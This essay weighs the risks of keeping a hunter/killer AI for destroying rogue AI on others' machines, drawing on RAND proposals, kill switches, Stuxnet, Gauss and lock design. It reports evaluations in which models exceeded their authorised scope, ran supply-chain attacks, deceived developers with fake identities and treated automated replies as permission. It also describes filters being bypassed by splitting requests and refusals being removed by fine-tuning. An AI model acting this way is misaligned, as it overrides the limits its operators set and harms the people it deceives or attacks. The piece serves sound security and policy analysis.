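# Defensive AI that can destroy other AI systems: the risks of keeping such a capability

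## What a destructive defensive AI is, and the argument against keeping one

A destructive defensive AI is an AI system whose purpose is to disable or remove hostile AI systems on machines that its operator does not control. It is intended for an emergency in which a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend, has copied itself onto many computers whose owners cannot or will not stop it. The remaining technical options are to break the machines, cut them off from each other, or send in software that finds and destroys the rogue AI. The argument against keeping such software ready is that it is also a weapon that works against many other targets, and it may do more harm over its life than the emergency that justified it.

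Owners can fail to remove an AI system from their machines for ordinary reasons. Many would not know it was there. Others would know but lack the skill to remove it, or would live under a government that refuses to help. A few might want to keep it if it earns them money.

The company that trained the AI cannot solve this by turning off its own servers, because a trained model is a file that can be copied. The file contains the model weights, a very long list of numbers produced by training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Every copy works as well as the original. The developer has no special power over a copy on a stranger's server, and deleting that copy leaves any others intact.

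RAND, an American research organisation, has run this case as a crisis exercise four times with different participants. The players, who had to advise the President, first faced a massive cyberattack that the US government was struggling to attribute. About a week later in game time, they learned that the source was uncontrolled AI agents, which were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure and undermining economies and militaries. The delay matters because a tool that hunts AI systems is no use until somebody knows that an AI system is responsible. Nobody can say with confidence how near such a case is. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* reports that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has said swarms of rogue agents could "take over the entire internet" within six to twelve months, but this is a second-hand account of one executive's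 forecast.

Removing software from a machine without the owner's help requires gaining access to it first. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to gain access or control. When the software's maker learns of the flaw, it usually issues a repair, called a patch, and the exploit then works only on machines without the patch. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker does not know about, or an exploit for one. Because no patch exists, a carefully maintained machine is as vulnerable to a zero-day as a neglected one.

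### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines what the United States could do against a rogue AI alone, on short notice and with worldwide reach. It considers only the worst case, in which the AI has spread across the globe or soon will, and threatens human well-being and the continuity of the US government.

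Two of his three options are blunt. One is to explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere so that the electromagnetic pulse burns out electronics. He estimates that it would take about 150 detonations to expose a tenth of the Earth's land to a strong enough pulse. Ordinary buildings would shield much of the equipment inside, and other nuclear powers might well mistake the detonations for a first strike. The other option is to shut down the Internet, for instance through the servers that translate website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run the root of that system are headquartered in the United States, which would make this easier. But a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly, and even a successful shutdown would only contain the rogue AI. People would still have to remove it, and organise the removal without the Internet.

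So the third option, software that follows the rogue AI wherever it has gone, could fill a gap. Vermeer considers this highly speculative, but more likely to work than the other two options. He describes two designs.

Digital vermin, an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would fight over computing power. The picture is ecological. The rogue AI is a new form of life taking over a habitat, and the defenders release a pest that eats the same food. In practice the vermin would copy themselves onto machines wherever the rogue AI has spread and use up the processors on pointless calculations. Vermeer compares them to malicious programs that hijack computers to mine cryptocurrency, minus the cryptocurrency. They would need:

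- advanced offensive cyber capabilities, enough to establish themselves on new systems and keep running there;
- the ability to modify themselves, so as to colonise unfamiliar environments and hold their own against the rogue AI;
- ideally, an embedded kill switch, so that people can clear them away afterwards.

With the word "ideally," Vermeer treats the kill switch as optional, for two reasons. In a bad enough crisis, cleaning up may be a secondary concern. The switch would also be a weak point that the rogue AI could find and use to turn the tool off.

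Hunter/killer AI would go further and remove the rogue AI from each system it had infected. Vermeer also gives it three minimum characteristics. It needs the same offensive cyber capabilities as the vermin. It must be able to disrupt, contain or eradicate an adaptable opponent with a lot of computing power. And it must remain under human control or be "effectively aligned with humans", meaning that its goals must match what people want.

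He doubts that anyone can have both the strength and the control. An opponent without restraints can act immediately and improvise, so a hunter that waits for permission or works under another AI's supervision may lose. The paper introduces these designs as "tool AI", narrow models with their agency removed or restricted, but the job they are meant to do requires much of that agency.

Vermeer suggests that greater computing power could make up for the hunter's restraints. The rogue AI would have to gather computing power from scattered devices and fight their defences to keep it, while the hunter's operator could give the hunter whole data centres. If capability follows computing power, this might be enough. But the advantage lasts only while the network connects the data centres to the infected machines. In the layered plan he sketches, the hunter would therefore probably have to come before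 the Internet shutdown measures, as he proposes, because a shutdown could cut that connection.

He considers offensive capability practical to achieve because the rogue AI would presumably already have it, which makes sense in the middle of a crisis. But he also wants options that the United States could use on short notice, and a hunter/killer AI would have to be built, tested and stored beforehand. His design therefore tends to lead to a standing capability, one that its operator keeps ready between uses. He names unintended consequences, loss of control, and weaknesses that the rogue AI could exploit as risks. These all concern the machines, while the argument below against keeping such a tool is mostly about people.

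The argument against keeping a hunter applies even to one that Vermeer would count as a success. If an engineer solves the control problem completely, the hunter will obey whoever has the controls, including a thief. Vermeer accepts either human control or alignment, which obscures a serious choice between them, because a system with good goals of its own might refuse a bad order and an obedient one would not.

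### Owner-side shutdown

Most of what companies and legislators call an AI kill switch is owner-side shutdown, not a destructive defensive AI. Owner-side shutdown means stopping an AI through authority that someone already has over the machine, account or network it runs on.

CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, sells a clear example called the AI Kill Switch, which it launched on 3 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an 'off switch' for misbehaving AI agents*. It runs through the Falcon sensor, a program that customers have installed on their own computers. When an authorised administrator decides that an AI agent has gone wrong and triggers the switch, the sensor stops the agent. At launch, it could do this only at the network gateway, with support for individual computers coming "soon". A policy then keeps the agent from restarting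 on that machine or group of machines, the agent loses its access to the company network, and a log records each action. None of these steps involves breaking into a computer. But if the agent has copied itself to a computer outside the company, the administrator can't stop that copy because the company has no sensor there.

Competing products differ more in their triggers and targets than in their reach. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists several, including one from Trust3 AI that can activate automatically when an agent's security score drops below a set level. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, targets the credentials an agent needs to work, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. AI developers also have their own ways to stop agents. Axios reports that an AI monitor at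 OpenAI alerts staff to dangerous behaviour by an agent, and the staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

Shutting down the right AI agent is hard even for a person with full authority to do it. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga told Cybernews that stopping an agent is easy compared with knowing which one to stop in time. He was talking about a company with its own logs and list of agents. A hunter/killer AI that arrives on a stranger's computer has neither, and it has to tell the rogue AI from the other software running there.

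The proposed American law also relies on existing authority. The 13 July draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that offer such a system to others and took in at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Those companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop the model from running, to end or suspend users' access, and to shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability, with penalties of up to $20 million a day if it disobeyed. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order itself, and the government would not get direct access to the company's servers or a universal switch.

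This kind of power does not reach copies of a model outside the company's control. The draft bill's list of loss-of-control scenarios includes an AI system gaining unauthorised access to its own model weights, which is the first step of an escape. Yet the bill's remedies all act on the company's own service. They are the right ones if the weights haven't left the company, but if a copy is already running on a server in another country, it will keep running even if the company fully complies with the order. The bill also exempts anyone who operates a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

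Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI kill switch bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026) reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu wanted it passed before the Congress ended.

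Practitioners tend to accept this limit. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security, in IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, calls a universal switch "near impossible to implement today" and compares it to shutting down the Internet globally. He advises companies to manage the agents they control and keep all others out. That is sensible for a company, but it doesn't address machines whose owners are careless, unaware or unwilling to act, and those are the only machines for which anyone needs a destructive defensive AI.

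### What it takes to enter other people's machines

The Welchia worm of 2003 shows what crossing that line involves. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer without anyone's help. In August of that year, a worm called Blaster infected large numbers of Windows machines through a flaw for which Microsoft had already issued a patch. Within about a week, Welchia was spreading too. It deleted any copy of Blaster it found, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, and then spread to other machines.

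Welchia's author may have meant well. But the machines' owners had not agreed to run it, so it had to break in, and it used the same flaw as Blaster. It also ran on machines that had never had Blaster, and its constant search for new ones clogged networks with traffic. Until it deleted Blaster, Welchia did what Blaster did. The helpful part was a short piece of code at the end, which a different author could have replaced with anything.

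It is unclear whether any government or company is building an AI version of this as of December 2026. In late 2025 Vermeer was still discussing both of his designs as concepts, and he thought it too early to determine most of the technical requirements for digital vermin. The commercial kill switches are not early versions of his designs, because they can't do anything without the customer's permission. A military or intelligence programme is unlikely to be announced, so the lack of an announcement would prove little either way.

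Some components of a destructive defensive AI are already on sale. CrowdStrike's (2026) announcement of SafeMind describes an offensive model that finds attack paths and a defensive model that closes them. The company provides the standalone models through a "trusted access" programme. Customers use these models on their own systems, so SafeMind is not a destructive defensive AI. However, a security vendor has found it worthwhile to build an attacking AI for defence, and has chosen to limit access to it.

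### The argument in five premises

The case against keeping a destructive defensive AI runs as follows.

1. Disabling AI on machines one does not control requires a general attack capability.
2. People can separate the targeting rule from that capability. A targeting rule is any instruction, training, filter or lock meant to limit which systems the tool will attack.
3. The capability persists between uses, and so is exposed to loss or misuse the whole time.
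4. Redirection, seizure, theft, copying and imitation are, taken together, likely enough to matter.
5. The resulting harm may exceed the harm that the tool prevents.

The fourth premise covers five different events. In redirection, the people who already control the tool use it against other targets, as when a government that built it for rogue AI turns it on a rival's power stations. In seizure, an intruder takes command of the tool where it runs, without taking a copy. In theft, an unauthorised party obtains a working copy of the tool or of its parts. In copying, or reconstruction, someone rebuilds some of the tool from its outputs or from the traces it leaves on machines. In imitation, a rival who knows or suspects that the tool exists builds an equivalent without any access to the original.

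The harm in the last premise is counterfactual harm, meaning harm that would not have happened, or would have come later, if nobody had built the tool. If criminals would have had equally good attack software a month later anyway, then stealing the tool gives them that capability a month early. The dispute is about the tool's net security effect, which is the expected harm it prevents minus the counterfactual harm.

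Some premises matter more to the argument than others. If nobody could remove the tool's targeting rule, a thief could use it only against rogue AI, and most of the danger would disappear, though a rival might still build a version without the rule. If the capability existed only for the few days of a crisis, there would be little time to steal it. Someone could also accept the first four premises and still favour the tool, believing that a rogue AI loose on the world's computers would be much worse than another leaked cyber weapon. The word "may" in the fifth premise allows for this reply. The argument shows a serious drawback to keeping the tool, but deciding whether to keep it also requires estimates of how likely and how large the possible harms are.

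### Does the job need a general attack capability?

To destroy a rogue AI, the tool has to find the machines running it and break into them. It needs enough privilege on each machine to stop another program. It then has to recognise the rogue AI among the other software, remove it along with anything that would restart it, and move on to the next machine. Only the recognition step is specific to AI. Any intruder needs the other capabilities, and a tool that has them could just as easily stop a hospital's database. Vermeer lists advanced offensive cyber capabilities as the first characteristic of both his designs, although one of the designs only wastes processor time.

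It is less clear how general the capability must be. Welchia's was narrow, since it could enter only Windows machines with particular holes, and it became less useful as owners patched them. A tool that narrow might be enough against a rogue AI confined to one type of server with one known flaw, and the risk of keeping it would be fairly modest. Some cases require no attack at all. If the rogue AI runs on computers rented from a cloud company, asking the company to shut it down may be enough, which is again owner-side shutdown.

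In the emergency that motivates the idea, though, the rogue AI is on many kinds of machine, under many owners, and it adapts. Welchia tried to patch the machines it entered, which would have kept out later worms that used the same hole, and a rogue AI could do the same. Vermeer notes that digital vermin would work only if the rogue AI had not somehow "inoculated" its machines against them. If the rogue AI closes every hole it knows of, the defenders need zero-days it has not found, or an AI that can find new ones faster than it can. A more capable rogue AI therefore takes a more general and more dangerous tool to beat, so the first premise looks right for the hard cases.

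A good reply to it is that the tool could attack the AI and leave the computers alone. AI systems have weaknesses that other software lacks. The best known is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, an email or a message. An AI agent reads the text in the course of its work and follows the instructions as though they came from its user, so nobody has to break into the machine. According to TechRadar, the CrowdStrike platform that contains the AI Kill Switch also detects prompt injection, so the weakness is familiar enough in ordinary business agents for companies to pay for protection. A developer could also plant a trigger during training, a rare string of text that makes its own models stop. A tool made only of such tricks could not open a bank's database or switch off a power station, so if it worked, the first premise would be false as written.

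Its effectiveness against a rogue AI is doubtful. A rogue AI that screens what it reads, or reads little from strangers, is hard to reach this way, and people who hold its weights can try to train out a planted trigger. Even if the rogue AI stopped, its weights would still be on the disk, and a simple script could start it again.

To destroy the rogue AI, the injected text would have to make it delete its own weights, using the control it already has over the machine. But an operator who can make it do that can probably make it do other things too. If the rogue AI controls a hundred thousand computers, an operator who can give it orders controls them as well. The tool would then provide, through the rogue AI, the general attack capability it was supposed to do without. Only a weakness that makes an AI system halt, and allows no other command, avoids this problem.

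If somebody finds such a weakness, the tool is much narrower than a hunter/killer AI, and the first premise needs rewriting to say that the job takes either a general attack capability or one that works on a whole class of AI systems. The weakness would affect the whole class, since there is no reason to expect rogue AI systems to share a flaw that well-behaved ones lack. A trigger that a developer planted in its models would stop every customer's copy along with the stray ones. It would halt coding assistants, customer-service agents, and whatever a hospital or a power company ran on AI by then. It would also halt defensive AI, such as the monitor that alerts OpenAI's staff when an agent misbehaves and the model that CrowdStrike sells for closing off attacks. An intruder who stole the tool would have good reason to use it on those defenses first.

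## Whether the targeting rule stays with the capability

The second premise of the argument against keeping a hunter/killer AI is that people can separate its targeting rule from its ability to attack. This premise doesn't depend on how accurately the rule identifies rogue AIs, because even a perfectly accurate rule gives no protection after a thief has deleted it.

A developer could put the targeting rule in several places. Training can make the model refuse certain targets or leave it without knowledge of them. Separate filtering software can monitor the model's work and block some of it. The operator can give the model a list of permitted targets with each task. A lock can stop the tool from starting without an authorisation key. The developer can also encrypt the payload, the part of the tool that does the damage, so that only information found on the intended target can decrypt it.

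The table shows what remains of each rule for a legitimate operator, a thief who has the model weights, and a rival who knows how the tool works but has no copy.

| Form of the rule | Legitimate operator | Thief with the weights | Rival with only the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Remain until the operator retrains the model | Come with the weights, but the thief can often remove them | Nothing |
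| Knowledge left out of training | Remains missing until someone teaches it | Remains missing until someone teaches it | Nothing |
| Separate filter | Operator can switch it off | Nothing | Nothing |
| List of permitted targets | Operator can rewrite it | Thief writes a new one | Nothing |
| Authorisation key | Stops staff who lack the key | Strong if it encrypts the weights, weak if it is only a check at the start | Nothing |
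| Payload encrypted to its target | No limit if the operator kept the original | Strong if the thief has only the locked copy and cannot guess the key | Keeps the payload's method secret |

The last column is nearly empty because a rival who builds a new tool decides which rules to give it.

### A filter outside the weights

In September 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) describes them as "sharing identical model weights". Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted get direct access to it.

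Fable's cyber safeguard works in two stages. A small detector, called a probe, reads the numbers that the model computes internally and flags any conversation that seems to be about cybersecurity. A second language model then examines the flagged conversation along with the probe's output and decides whether to block it. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead on most interfaces.

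The filter makes a big difference to what a user can do. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model had to write working exploits for flaws in Firefox 147 that the next version fixed. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that normally contains an attack. With the safeguards off, the model succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic did not report a separate score for Fable, because the filter triggered so consistently on cyber tests that users were in effect getting Opus 4.8.

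Anthropic's filter is a serious obstacle to anyone who has to reach the model through Anthropic's servers. Trajectory Labs, a testing company hired by Anthropic, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable to reproduce known exploits, and never obtained a complete working exploit from Fable alone. However, in February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an automated technique for defeating the safeguards of even the best-defended systems.

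The filter is a separate set of programs that Anthropic runs around the model, so anyone who stole the weights would run the model without it. The thief would have the same capability whether the copy came from a server for Fable or one for Mythos.

Legitimate operators can switch filters off too. AISI, which tests models for the British government, does this with the developers' agreement, and OpenAI says that in one set of tests this was done to measure the model's underlying capability. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed with their safeguards disabled. The median successful run by the newer model cost $168. The network had automated defences but nobody responding to the attack, some standard Windows protections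 were off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The result still shows how much attack capability a filter may be hiding, though it doesn't show that the models could take over any well-defended company.

The operator of a hunter/killer AI would also have reason to switch off a filter like Fable's, because it would stop the hunter from doing its job. The hunter needs a filter that allows attacks on rogue AI and blocks all others, and such a filter has to identify the target from the information it is given. Testers at Trajectory Labs exploited this kind of limit. Fable's safeguards had blocked requests that stated the aim openly, so in ten sessions the testers split an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and never showed Fable the target or the overall aim. Six sessions led to no working exploit, and the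 other four succeeded only with the help of a second, weaker model. An operator who wanted to redirect a hunter could similarly describe a rival's server as a machine infected with rogue AI.

Where the tool runs also affects whether its filter stays in place. An operator can keep a filter around a hunter while it runs in the operator's own data centres. Digital vermin would have to carry the filter onto other people's machines, where anyone who captured a copy could remove the filter.

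### A list of permitted targets

AI security testing already uses written instructions that list permitted targets. In one series of tests, according to OpenAI, AISI's instructions named the networks that the AI agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not. The agents had live Internet access so that they could download tools. AISI ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two actions outside its authorisation while looking for a way into the simulated network. AISI later published a study of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised supply-chain attack. A supply-chain attack corrupts software so that the people who install it give the attacker access to their systems. AISI describes the agents' actions as sustained and directed at real people and organisations.

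Nobody had told the agents explicitly what they could and could not do with the open Internet, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause. In September 2026, AISI reported a follow-up in which the Internet was also simulated, so that no real system was at risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, with its cyber filters off, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews.

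AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated Internet target. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

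The main doubt about these results is that Astra may have noticed the environment was simulated and acted differently as a result. AISI thinks the model might attempt the same things outside a simulation. OpenAI designed its normal safeguards to block this behaviour, but all three models ran without filters, so the percentages do not measure how many attacks those safeguards would have stopped.

As for the second premise, the list is a piece of text that limits the model only as far as training has made the model obey text of that kind. A thief would only have to write a different list, which an obedient model would follow just as closely.

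A developer could train the model to require proof of authority before it accepts a new list. This is hard if all the evidence reaches the model as text, because a thief who controls everything the model reads can forge whatever evidence it was trained to accept, unless the proof depends on a secret the thief lacks. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does.

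### Rules inside the weights

A trained refusal at least stays with the model when someone copies it. Anthropic tested Fable with its production filters off and no standing instructions, and 94.67% of its responses to harmful requests were harmless. On the company's consumer website, where written instructions accompany every conversation, the figure was 99.53%. The test covered 16 policy areas, so the numbers are not specific to cyberattacks. Still, they suggest that most of the model's restraint on single requests of this kind was in the weights, so a thief would have to remove or bypass it.

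People who have a model's weights can often remove its trained safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Anthropic's training process also produces a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards, so a thief who found that version would not need to fine-tune it to remove them.

Trained restraint can also vary between settings, even when no one has tampered with it. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in realistic browsing and office environments and found it significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions. In AISI's simulation of security work, which is much closer to what a hunter would do, Astra attacked out-of-scope software more than four times as often as Sol. The two tests measured different things under different safeguards, so both findings may be right.

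Researchers have tried to make safeguards tamper-resistant, meaning that an attacker can't remove them by fine-tuning the model. Up to 2025, other researchers could consistently undo the existing techniques within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Training a model to refuse leaves its dangerous knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to undo the refusal.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tries to keep knowledge out of models by removing text about dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications, from their training data. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on general tests and badly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. According to EleutherAI, a research group involved in the work, the researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models directly on expert-labelled papers about biological risks, a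 stronger attack than training away refusals. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this training.

That is an improvement, because a thief now has to teach the model a subject, which takes more data and computing power than changing a habit. But the figures cover only as much retraining as the researchers tried, and a government with a stolen model could do more.

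Results from models that work on genetic sequences and proteins are less encouraging. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the research organisation GovAI, describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on sequences from 110 harmful human viruses partly restored the missing capability. GovAI concludes that leaving data out slows or deters an adversary but does not block one. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* also found that fine-tuning could quickly recover excluded knowledge in some cases, and that the model may already have learned some of the dangerous information from the permitted data. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering worked well in open protein models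 but was "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

These findings do not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, which tested language models on written knowledge, but they show that its result does not hold in every case. How long a gap lasts seems to depend on how much of the missing subject someone can infer from what remains and how easily a thief can get the missing data.

A destructive defensive AI is a bad candidate for this method in any case, because it has to know how to break into computers. The developer could leave out only knowledge the hunter doesn't need, perhaps about the industrial controllers that run pumps and turbines. A rogue AI needs powerful computers, so a hunter would rarely have to touch these controllers. If a hunter that knew nothing about them were stolen, it would at first be a poor tool for sabotaging a power station.

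I expect that protection to be weak against a patient thief. According to Help Net Security, the models that solved AISI's simulated network formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them, and built their own tools as they went. An AI that can do this can study an unfamiliar controller or read its manual. It could also do great damage to a power company through the company's ordinary computers, which a hunter has to understand anyway.

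### Stuxnet and Gauss

Conventional cyber weapons have had targeting rules for years. Two of these weapons show the difference between a rule that someone can delete and one that works as a lock.

In June 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. It spread between Windows computers through USB drives and local networks, using four zero-day vulnerabilities. On each computer it searched for the Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial controllers and, if it found it, checked the attached equipment for frequency converters, which set a motor's speed. It changed the motor speeds only if the converters came from one of two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian, and ran at the high speeds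 typical of centrifuges.

The rule seems to have limited the damage. Symantec, a security company, counted about 100,000 infected machines by the end of September 2010, around 60% of them in Iran, and there are no confirmed cases of Stuxnet physically damaging a plant elsewhere. But the rule covered only the payload, so it did not stop the worm from spreading to tens of thousands of machines that had no connection with Natanz, each holding a copy that a specialist could study.

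Within months of Stuxnet's discovery, analysts had published detailed accounts of its code. The program used a set of comparisons to check for the right equipment, then went ahead or stopped. Someone with the skill to adapt it could change or skip those comparisons, and could also edit the date in June 2012 after which it would stop spreading.

Adapting the payload to another factory would have taken a lot of engineering, because the attack depended on how those particular centrifuges behaved. The means of entry were much easier to reuse. One of the zero-days let a Windows shortcut file run an attacker's code as soon as someone viewed the folder containing it. Criminals were using that flaw to spread unrelated malware within weeks of its discovery, before Microsoft issued a patch. The targeting rule was never attached to that part of the weapon, and a hunter/killer AI consists largely of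 parts like it.

Gauss, a spying program found mostly in Lebanon, used a stronger targeting rule. Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, announced its discovery in August 2012. Gauss stole passwords and bank details. It also placed on USB drives an encrypted payload that Kaspersky could not read because the program did not contain the key.

The program tried to build the key from whatever computer it was on. It collected the entries in a Windows setting that lists where to look for programs, and the names of the folders in which programs were installed. It then tried these in pairs. Each pair went through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a number of fixed length and that nobody can practically run backwards. If *p* is an entry from the first list, *f* is a folder name, and *H* is the hash function applied 10,000 times, the program computed two numbers:

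- *v* = *H*(*p*, *f*, *s*₁), which it compared with a value stored in the program;
- *k* = *H*(*p*, *f*, *s*₂), which it used as the decryption key if *v* matched.

The values *s*₁ and *s*₂ were fixed strings that kept the two results different. An analyst could read both strings and the stored value, but none of these revealed *p* or *f*. Deleting the comparison didn't help, because on the wrong machine the program would calculate the wrong key and decrypt the payload into nonsense. The analyst had to guess the names, and each guess took 10,000 rounds of hashing. Kaspersky tried millions of combinations, failed, and publicly asked cryptographers for help. Nobody is publicly known to have decrypted the payload.

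James Riordan and Bruce Schneier had described this general technique in 1998 under the name environmental key generation. It is the clearest counterexample to the second premise, since a person who captures the weapon doesn't get a usable payload. But whoever wrote Gauss must have had the payload in readable form before encrypting it. They could therefore have locked it to a different target, and a thief who broke into their computers might find the original. The rest of Gauss, including the parts that stole passwords, was readable even in captured copies.

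The lock works only if its developers know something about the target in advance that other people would find hard to guess. Gauss's developers apparently knew which programs their target had installed. Defenders against a rogue AI would not know this about machines they had never seen, and no single configuration would fit them all. If they based the lock on a trait all the machines share, such as a powerful processor, anyone could guess it.

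If the defenders know which model has escaped and have a copy, they might do better to calculate the key from its weights. The payload would then open on any machine that held the same weights file, whoever owned the machine. A thief without the weights could not open the payload, because nobody could guess the contents of a file that large.

This would be a much better targeting rule than a list or a filter, but it would have several weaknesses. Changing one number in a file changes its hash, so the rogue AI could defeat the lock by slightly altering its own weights. Calculating the key from features that survive small changes would help, but would also make the key easier to guess. Anyone who already had the model, such as its developer or a person who had captured a copy, could open the payload and then use it without the lock. The hunter also has to break into a machine before it can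 read the files there, so, as with Stuxnet, the targeting rule would not cover the means of entry, which is the most reusable part of the weapon.

A government that wanted a hunter ready before an emergency would also have to store it without this lock, because nobody can calculate a key from a rogue AI that does not exist yet. Adding the lock when the emergency came would protect copies captured in the field but not the stored original, which would be exposed for longest.

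### The locks on nuclear weapons

The stored original needs a different kind of lock, one that depends on its operator's authority. The best-known precedent is the permissive action link, a lock built into a nuclear weapon so that no one can arm it without the right code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, largely because it worried about the security of its weapons in allied countries. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. The designers put the lock deep inside the weapon, so that bypassing it means taking apart a complicated and dangerous machine.

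A software lock cannot rely on physical difficulty. If the lock is only a code check that runs before the program starts, a thief can remove it, just as a programmer could edit the checks in Stuxnet. Limiting the number of attempts would not help either, because the thief can keep copying the file and start again with a fresh copy each time.

Encryption solves both problems while the tool is in storage. If the operator encrypts the weights with a long random key and keeps the key elsewhere, a thief who takes only the file can't use it. Editing the program or making extra copies doesn't help because there are too many possible keys to try, so the second premise is false for this thief.

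Encryption protects the model's weights only until the operator uses the tool. The computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an intruder or employee who copies them at that point has an unencrypted version. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which is destroyed when it is used, a model decrypted for one exercise works just as well afterwards. Requiring two people to supply parts of the key would make secret use harder, but the decrypted weights would still be in the computer's memory while the model runs.

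A permissive action link also contains no rule about targets. It controls only who can arm a nuclear weapon. An authorisation key for a hunter/killer AI would have the same limitation, so a president who could unlock it against a rogue AI could also unlock it against a foreign bank.

Digital vermin would be even harder to lock in this way. They would have to decrypt themselves on a stranger's computer in order to run there, so the key would have to travel with them or reach them over the network. The rogue AI they were sent to fight might already control that computer and could then read the key as it arrived.

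## Keeping a destructive capability ready over time

The third premise is that the capability persists between uses, and someone could steal or misuse it at any time. An attack on a rogue AI might last days or weeks, but an operator who wants to be ready for that attack has to keep the hunter for years beforehand.

The operator keeps more than a single file, and the parts lose value at different speeds.

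- Exploits age fastest. Some last only a few weeks before a patch appears, and others last many years.
- Model weights do not wear out. Their value falls only as other people's models overtake them and as software makers repair the flaws they can find.
- Supporting software, such as the programs that control the hunter and help it recognise a rogue AI, needs regular changes to keep up with the systems around it. A competent thief can make those changes too.
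- Trained staff have skills that go out of date over some years, but the operator can't take back what they know when they leave.
- Documents outlast the exploits they describe, because a method of attack often works again on a different flaw.
- Public knowledge that such a tool works never expires.

Researchers have measured the decay of exploits. The other entries are rough judgements.

### How a small yearly risk adds up

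Suppose that in any one year an operator has a probability *h* of losing control of the tool to a thief, an intruder or a member of staff. The probability of getting through *n* years without a loss is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one loss is

1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

With a yearly risk *h* of 3%, the chance of ten safe years is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, which leaves a 26% chance of a loss. Over twenty years, the chance of a loss is 46%. If the operator keeps copies at three sites, each with an independent 3% risk, the chance of losing at least one copy over ten years is about 60%. At the same rate, a tool that existed for only one month would have a risk of about 0.25%. The 3% is only an illustration, because nobody knows the true value of *h* for a hunter/killer AI.

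The formula assumes that the yearly risk stays the same and that a safe year is no evidence about the next one, and neither assumption is quite right. Suppose the operator thinks it equally likely that its security is perfect and that it carries a 6% yearly risk. The average yearly risk is still 3%, but the ten-year risk falls to 23%. However, *h* could rise as attackers improve or learn that the tool exists. Unless the yearly risk keeps shrinking towards zero, a loss becomes likely if the operator keeps the tool long enough.

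Retiring the tool prevents later thefts but doesn't remove copies that were already stolen. If a thief copies the tool in its third year and the operator retires it in its fifth, the operator loses the protection and the thief still has a working copy. The operator may not know about the theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, make a similar point about software flaws, which several parties can know about at once.

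An operator who discovers a leak can report the flaws to the software makers, whose patches will make the stolen exploits less useful. This takes time because many owners patch late, as the damage from the leaked American exploit EternalBlue showed in 2017. There is no similar remedy for stolen model weights, because the model can look for new flaws after the old ones are patched.

### How long a zero-day lasts

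*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart (2017), provides the best-known figures on how long exploits last. The study covers more than 200 zero-day exploits held by a private research group between 2002 and 2016. On average, 6.9 years passed between the discovery of a flaw and the public learning of it. A quarter of the exploits lasted less than about 1.5 years, and another quarter more than 9.5 years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the group's stock.

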